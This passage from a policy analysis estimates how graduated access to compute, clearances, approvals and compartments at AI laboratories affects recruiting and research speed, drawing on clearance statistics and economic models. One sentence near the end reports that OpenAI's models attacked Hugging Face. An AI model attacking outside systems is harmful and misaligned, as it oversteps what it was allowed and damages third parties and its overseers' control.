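A laboratory would lose more candidates if they had to wait for the deepest checks to finish. The American government publishes the best figures on how long such checks take. ClearanceJobs reports that a first Top Secret clearance for a defence contractor's employee now takes 243 days, or about eight months. Officials take 20 days to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. Both have slowed during 2026, from 227 and 156 days in the first quarter of the government's financial year (ClearanceJobs, 2026). Those earlier figures covered only the fastest 90% of cases, and people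 with complicated foreign ties are probably common among the slowest tenth.

Other official figures look much better because they measure something else. The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* reports that investigations for high-risk posts, including those that need a Top Secret clearance, now take 60 days, down from 157. This excludes the time taken to open and decide a case. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, identifies five different measures of processing time and notes that officials changed one quarter's government-wide figure for Secret clearances from 104 days to 92 without saying so. GAO, Congress's auditor, has also found inaccurate and incomplete statistics in the data officials use to oversee the process. Recruiters therefore have reason to treat any single figure as approximate.

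A private laboratory can't grant a government clearance, but its own checks would probably be faster, since it controls the decision and has fewer cases. Even checks as slow as the government's would cause little delay if the laboratory started them when the candidate accepted the offer and required them only for access to frontier weights. A typical Top Secret decision takes eight months, and a researcher who spent two months on theory, two on supervised experiments and six working within a quota wouldn't reach the frontier-weights stage until after ten. If the laboratory required the same check before granting any compute, the theory-only stage would last eight months, and few people with another offer would accept that.

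Hiring people who already hold a clearance would avoid the wait. But there are few of them in AI, and ClearanceJobs expects demand to surge as the government pays more attention to AI security.

Some foreign researchers must also wait for an export licence, because showing them controlled technology counts as an export to their home country. Federal regulations generally give officials 90 days to settle an application or refer it to the President, but some delays, such as waiting for the applicant to supply more information, don't count. No published figure shows how long applications for AI researchers take.

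### A workforce from abroad

Any rule that slows foreign researchers affects a large part of the field. As of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad, according to a CSET figure that Khawam and Schnabel cite in Just Security. They also cite a newer count by MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy. Of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences, 38% earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

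The most careful data covers a broader group and stops in 2021. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked academic papers to US Census employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers. Between 2011 and 2021, about 45% of those in industry were born in the United States, down from 51% in the previous decade. Another 19% were born in China and 10% in India. The number of American-born researchers still rose by about 4,300 because the field grew quickly.

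None of these figures shows the share of staff who would need a licence, because many foreign-born researchers have become citizens or permanent residents, whom the export rule exempts. A laboratory of 1,000 researchers with the same make-up as the census data would have about 550 foreign-born staff. If half of them had become citizens or permanent residents, the rule could affect about 275 people. Laboratories don't publish the real number.

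Very little is known about how foreign staff reacted when the government's June 2026 order cut them off from Anthropic's newest models. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report in The Information that the order revived concern across the industry about a crackdown on foreign talent, but no published survey shows how many people considered leaving. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, announced his move from DeepMind to Anthropic while the order was in force, but he is American and would have kept his access.

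A longer order may well do more harm. Aiken and colleagues report that 44% of the foreign graduates in the 2020 survey who worked in the United States said immigration concerns were among the most important considerations in choosing their first job after the doctorate. These graduates already depend on the government for permission to stay, and may not want a job in which it can also take away their tools. They also have alternatives abroad. China recruits through programmes such as Qiming and has approached leading researchers with no ties to the country.

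A theory-only stage that applied to everyone would at least not single out researchers whose access requires an export licence. It could also reduce their disadvantage, since an American hired on the same day would be waiting for compute too. This works only if the licence arrives before the stage ends.

### If every employer had the same rule

Defenders of strict rules can point to the American nuclear weapons laboratories, which employ thousands of scientists who accepted clearances, searches and limits on what they may publish. But those laboratories face less competition for recruits than AI companies do, because a physicist can't legally work on nuclear weapons for a start-up, while an AI researcher can do much the same work for several rival companies.

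Government work in general was also unpopular with AI graduates. In the 2020 survey, 31% of respondents would consider working for the government, compared with 68% for a large company. They rated government jobs lowest for growth, colleagues and freedom to pursue their interests, so clearances may explain only a small part of the difference.

If all laboratories adopted the rule, each would lose far fewer recruits, because candidates could no longer avoid the wait by choosing a competitor. In the earlier example, a laboratory acting alone lost 30 people. If 20 of them had gone to other frontier laboratories and ten to start-ups and universities, a common rule would remove the reason for the 20 to go elsewhere but would not affect the other ten. Goldie's experience suggests that a well-known researcher can raise enough money for plenty of compute without joining a large company.

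Each laboratory would also have a reason to cheat, because it could gain an important recruit by quietly waiving the waiting period, and the others might never find out. The most famous candidates would probably demand such a waiver, and they are also likely to receive the most sensitive access. A common rule would therefore need outside auditors who could compare the date each person started with the date they first ran a job on the cluster.

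Competition law is a further obstacle to a joint security rule. Laboratories compete for staff, so an agreement among them to withhold compute from new recruits could look like an agreement to make jobs worse. In 2010, the US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over promises not to approach one another's employees. The companies settled, and four of them later paid $415 million to end a lawsuit by workers. The security rule has a better justification than those promises had, but a court might still ask whether a less restrictive measure would have worked.

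A legal requirement would be safer for the companies than a private agreement, and would also bind start-ups above a size set in the law. Alternatively, an independent body could publish a standard and let each laboratory decide separately whether to follow it. This carries less legal risk, but the first laboratory to adopt the standard would alone be at a disadvantage in recruitment until others followed.

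## The cost to the speed of research

Graduated access slows research in four ways. Newcomers can't run experiments, researchers of every rank wait for approvals, senior staff spend hours reviewing other people's work, and compartments stop researchers from combining ideas that would have been useful together. No laboratory has published measurements of these effects, so every estimate rests on assumptions, which a laboratory could replace with its own figures.

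### Thirty people without compute

If a laboratory with 200 researchers hires 60 a year to replace people who leave, and keeps each newcomer on theory for six months, then 30 people, or 15% of its researchers, are in the theory-only stage at any time. If their written work is worth 40% of an ordinary researcher's output, the laboratory loses 60% of the work of those 30 people. This equals the work of 18 researchers, or 9% of its labour.

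Progress falls by less than 9% because research also depends on compute, and the laboratory still has all its chips. If we assume for simplicity that progress varies with the square root of labour, the remaining 91% of the labour would slow progress by just under 5%. Over a year, the laboratory would lose about 17 days of progress.

The square root may give labour too much weight. A company that spends its research budget well hires people and buys chips until an extra dollar on either yields the same progress. Labour's share of spending then equals the percentage of progress the company loses when its labour falls by 1%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use this reasoning and cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion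 debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of research spending, which also leaves about a third for people. With a weight of a third instead of a half, the slowdown is about 3%.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Labour lost | Slowdown if labour's weight is a half | Slowdown if it is a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of theory, worth 40% of normal output | 9% | 4.6% | 3.1% |
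| Two months instead of six | 3% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Theory work worth 10% instead of 40% | 13.5% | 7.0% | 4.7% |
| Newcomers would have produced only 70% of normal output anyway | 4.7% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| The number of researchers doubles every year | 17.6% | 9.2% | 6.2% |

The last row is the most worrying for a frontier laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at such companies grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2023 and 2025. At a laboratory that doubles its staff every year, 29% of researchers have been there for less than six months. A fast-growing laboratory therefore has the strongest reason to keep the stage short, but it also has the most researchers it barely knows.

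The fourth row is probably closer to the truth than the first, because a newcomer with full access still spends weeks learning the code and the tools. The loss may be smaller still if researchers often duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this duplication in its model, so that doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of AI progress. However, none of these figures includes the loss of candidates who turn the job down because of the wait.

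### Who uses the spare chips

The calculation assumes that other researchers use the compute the newcomers would have used. If the laboratory divided its chips equally among all its researchers and left the newcomers' 15% idle, it would lose compute as well as labour, and the slowdown would rise from under 5% to about 12%. Sharing those chips among the other 170 researchers would give each about 18% more.

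Extra chips help only people with experiments ready to run. Laboratories where researchers already compete for computing time probably have plenty of experiments waiting, and the scheduler will start them without anyone having to decide who benefits. It can't do this on machines that a manager has reserved for next quarter's recruits, so it is better to leave those machines in the common pool until the recruits' quotas begin.

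Newcomers may also not have run the best experiments anyway. Henry Josephson's team at the University of Chicago found in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and test. Few laboratories would give a recruit a run of that size in the first months. If the team is right, the theory-only stage delays little of the most valuable research, and holdups in the fourth stage, where researchers propose large runs, delay much more of it.

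### How far people can replace chips

Economists have tried to measure whether AI laboratories can make up for a shortage of compute with more labour, or the reverse. They want to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up AI progress without more chips, but the answer also helps to estimate how much keeping people away from compute slows research.

The usual measure of how easily compute can replace researchers is the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which a laboratory increases its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a laboratory can make up for having less of one by using more of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the work. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

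*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from the wages, staff numbers and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58 when compute was measured by the raw number of operations, which means people and chips are easy to swap, but −0.10 when it was measured by the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could afford. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

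The answers differ because frontier models grew quickly. The price of an operation fell steeply compared with wages, and laboratories bought far more operations per researcher, as they would if chips could replace people. But each new frontier model took so many more operations that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories kept paying for them, which suggests researchers couldn't do without near-frontier experiments.

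Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments a company can run, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs, though the two sources may define research differently. An error in the assumed ratio would affect the elasticity only if it changed over time.

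Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote the later paper, which calls their earlier findings "inconclusive". Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a value in between, equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.83. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster, because they would run short of compute. The formula puts this limit at 32 times if labour and compute have equal weight, but at less than 8 times if labour's weight is a third.

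This dispute has little effect on the estimate for a theory-only stage. With equal weights on labour and compute, losing 9% of labour slows progress by 4.5% at an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, by 4.6% at Forethought's value, and by 5.5% at 0.1. The estimate changes greatly only if people and chips are perfect complements, in which case the slowdown is the full 9% if people are the scarce input and zero if chips are.

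It is hard to believe that labour has no effect on the speed of research when compute is fixed. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an imaginary company with the same compute as a normal AI laboratory but a fifth of the staff, all working 50 times more slowly. Anyone who expects this company to make much less progress accepts that labour matters too.

Better evidence would come from experiments. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A laboratory with graduated access could run a version of Ho and Whitfill's experiment at little cost by giving compute to one group of recruits after one month and to the next group after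 three months. To avoid resentment, everyone hired in the same week should get compute on the same date.

### When AI agents run the experiments

AI agents could either increase or reduce the slowdown from a theory-only stage. A researcher with agents gets much more done, so a newcomer without them falls further behind. Cunningham and colleagues collect self-reported estimates of the gain from AI tools, which range from 1.4–2 times in a METR survey of technical workers to roughly four times among Anthropic's staff. If a colleague with agents produces four times as much as before, theory work worth 40% of the old output is worth only 10% of the new. The slowdown then rises to 7%, as in the third row of the table. A newcomer who can use a released model without tools would lose less output.

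However, a colleague's agents can run the experiments the newcomer isn't allowed to. If each established researcher can direct a few more agents, the laboratory loses the newcomer's judgement about what to try but little of the practical work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies ask their researchers how far AI tools could replace a newly hired junior researcher. A laboratory that asked this would learn roughly how much it gives up by making juniors wait.

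Human labour could eventually become a tiny part of all research labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that an AI model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range from two million to 200 million. This assumes that AI models become as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than current models. Losing 30 people's coding would then barely slow the laboratory's research, but waiting for human approval would become a serious bottleneck.

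### Waiting for approval and doing the approving

Approvals can slow research more than the theory-only stage does because they affect everyone. Suppose an experiment takes 15 working days from idea to result, and approval adds two. A researcher who can do nothing useful while waiting completes 12% fewer experiments. One who fills half the wait with other work completes 6% fewer. That 6% loss is twice the labour lost to a two-month theory-only stage.

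Faster experiments make the same wait more harmful. If agents cut the 15 days to three, a two-day approval reduces the number of experiments by up to 40%. A laboratory that speeds up its research but not its approvals will therefore hear more complaints about the approvals. It can avoid most of the delay by requiring approval only for risky experiments. If one in ten experiments needs approval, the 6% loss falls to about 0.6%.

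Reviewing and supervising newcomers' work takes little time. If each of the 60 annual recruits writes two experiment plans that take three hours each to review, and runs five supervised experiments that take four hours each, the total is 1,560 hours a year, which is less than one full-time researcher works. Senior people have to do this work, and their time is worth more than average, but much of it would happen anyway in a laboratory that trains its recruits.

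Reviewing everyone's changes to shared code is the larger burden. If 200 researchers each spend half an hour a day on review, it takes about 6% of their working time. Agents increase the amount of code to review. Cunningham and colleagues cite a roughly eightfold rise between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 in the lines of code each engineer merges per day. Nobody can read eight times as much code with the same care, so laboratories will either spend more time on review, hand some of it to AI reviewers, or approve changes that no person has properly read.

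### What compartments cost

RAND's framework for protecting research methods gives the best published account of when secrecy starts to hinder AI work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the two lowest levels impose little burden. At the third, which is meant to stop insiders, the constraints become "noticeable", though defence contractors already work under similar ones. The fourth and fifth levels would "fundamentally reshape how organizations operate".

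Some of the higher measures would be particularly hard on AI researchers. The fourth level bans AI coding assistants that don't run locally. A frontier laboratory could run its own model instead, but a small organisation might have to give up its best tool. The fifth level bars anyone from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out this rule as a problem because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The fifth level also restricts travel and may include living quarters on site.

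Most of the experts RAND consulted, whether or not they favoured strong security, accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. They disagreed sharply about whether the benefits were worth it for a particular organisation. None of them had measured a slowdown, so RAND's levels show where the slowdown grows but not by how much.

### Szilard and Groves

The Manhattan Project gave people only the information they needed for their jobs and divided them into small teams that were not allowed to discuss one another's work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the US Army, called this "the very heart of security". He also believed it made the work faster by "making our people stick to their knitting", according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

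The physicist Leo Szilard thought compartmentalisation had slowed the atomic bomb project. After the war he told Congress that the United States had been slow to see that it could produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he said. People in different compartments of the project had held the two facts needed to see this.

In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, notes for a meeting with the US government's chief science administrator, Szilard (1944) wrote that from the autumn of 1940, scientists in different groups could not freely exchange views. Szilard and Enrico Fermi were studying fission at Columbia University, where Harold Urey was working on separating uranium isotopes. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant measurements but didn't realise that the separated isotope could make a small bomb. British physicists, who were free to discuss both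 subjects, realised this, and their government told the Americans in the middle of 1941.

Szilard is not a neutral witness. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* recounts that Groves distrusted him, drafted a letter in 1942 suggesting that the government intern him, and kept him under surveillance throughout the war. Szilard's notes also blame many delays on bad management instead of secrecy, including four months lost on an unsuitable contractor. He gave the project's water-cooled reactors and one of its uranium plants little better than even odds of working, and both worked. His best example is from 1940 and 1941, before Groves took over, so it is evidence against compartments in general more than against Groves's version of them.

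Other scientists supported parts of his complaint. Edward Condon left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, after a month, and compared working under the policy to having "three hands tied behind your back". James Franck conceded in 1945 that the Army had needed to be strict, but said it had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. Groves's claim that compartments improved efficiency is less well supported than these complaints, because he did not compare the project with one run differently. The compartments also did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, from giving the Soviet Union a substantial part of the bomb's technical design.

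The episode suggests that compartments may cause no delay for years and then hide a very valuable connection, whereas a theory-only stage slows research a little every month. If a laboratory's compartments had a 10% chance each year of delaying such a discovery by six months, the average loss would be 0.6 months a year, or 5%. Managers would find this loss much harder to notice than the steady delay from a theory-only stage, because researchers can't report ideas they never had. *Security Classification of Information* describes a similar problem among an organisation's leaders, who make wrong decisions because need-to-know rules have kept the relevant facts from them.

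A few people who can see across projects could reduce the risk. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, suggested in 1942 that more responsible scientists should be free of the compartments. An AI laboratory could apply this idea by letting a handful of thoroughly vetted senior researchers read the work of all projects and tell two teams when they should talk. Those researchers would also be the most valuable targets for a spy.

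### Whether laboratories will accept the delay

Even Groves let speed override security. He cleared J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct Los Alamos in 1943 against the advice of security officers who worried about Oppenheimer's Communist associations, and later recalled that "speed of accomplishment was paramount."

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, thinks AI companies have made the same choice more generally. In a post quoted by AsiaOne, he wrote that the leaders of competing laboratories "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, they will not adopt a rule that slows research by even a few per cent unless somebody makes them.

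OpenAI's reported transfer of a quarter of its production engineers to security work is some evidence against him, since a company that never gave up speed would have left them where they were. But the number of engineers who moved, the length of the transfer and the work they dropped are not known. The transfer also came the month after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, so it is better evidence that OpenAI accepts delay after a serious incident than that it accepts delay to prevent one. Moving so many people at once was probably also more disruptive than building the controls gradually would have been.

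Individual researchers, like their leaders, face a temptation to avoid safety procedures. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, a 2023 essay on LessWrong, argues that employees who don't believe in a risk will get around the procedures or leave for a company with fewer of them. A former worker at a biology laboratory told the essay's author that staff there generally put in as little safety effort as they could get away with. This is weak evidence, since it is one person's account of one workplace. But if researchers do evade the rules, an AI laboratory will lose less time than it expected and get less protection.

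### What the laboratory gets in return

The most obvious benefit is fewer incidents, but ordinary incidents cost too little to justify much delay. If a laboratory spends $1 billion a year on research and a two-month theory-only stage slows that research by 1.5%, the delay costs about $15 million a year. Estimates of the damage in the ByteDance case ran from about $1.1 million to $10 million, so the stage would have to prevent between two and 14 such incidents a year to pay for itself, and no laboratory is known to have had nearly that many.

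The case is stronger for rare disasters. The stage would break even if it reduced the yearly chance of a $200 million loss by 7.5 percentage points, which is still a large reduction for a measure that affects only newcomers. Harm to the public could be far greater than any loss to the company, in which case a much smaller reduction would be enough, but nobody has a reliable estimate of either the harm or its probability.

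Careful planning can also save compute. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers suggested that abundant AI labour might get more out of a fixed number of chips by removing subtle bugs, stopping unpromising runs early and designing more informative experiments, though some expected only a small effect. A human reviewer could achieve part of this. If reviews cut the share of compute that a laboratory wastes from 20% to 15%, useful compute would rise by 6%, and progress by about 3% if labour and compute have equal weight. This would recover about two-thirds of the loss from a six-month stage.

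But the saving requires reviews of everyone's experiments, because newcomers use only a small part of the cluster and better planning by them alone would save very little. A laboratory that wants the full benefit also has to accept some of the approval delay, and would do best to review the largest runs, where each mistake wastes the most compute.

### Whether slower is better

Some people would consider the slowdown itself a benefit. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that dramatically faster AI progress would worsen the risks from AI, and that companies should have strong safeguards in place before they automate AI research. On this view, a few weeks' delay gives researchers and governments slightly more time to prepare.

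The usual objection is that one laboratory can't slow the field by much. If five laboratories contribute equally to progress and one slows by 5%, the total slows by 1%, or less if the people it turned away join the other four. The cautious laboratory also loses influence over how the most capable models are built, and its safety researchers lose time along with the rest of its staff. Most of this objection would not apply if all five followed the same rule.

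How far a single laboratory would fall behind depends on how much AI progress speeds up further AI research. At present, a laboratory that is 5% slower falls a manageable two or three weeks further behind each year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate very roughly that, since coding agents appeared, each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9%. If each point raised it by 15%, progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips, and a short lag could grow into a long one. They add that the gain per point has been rising.

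Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may need strong protection to start preparing secure buildings and vetting programmes years ahead. A laboratory that also introduces its access stages now can find out which approvals are too slow while a mistake still delays research by only days.
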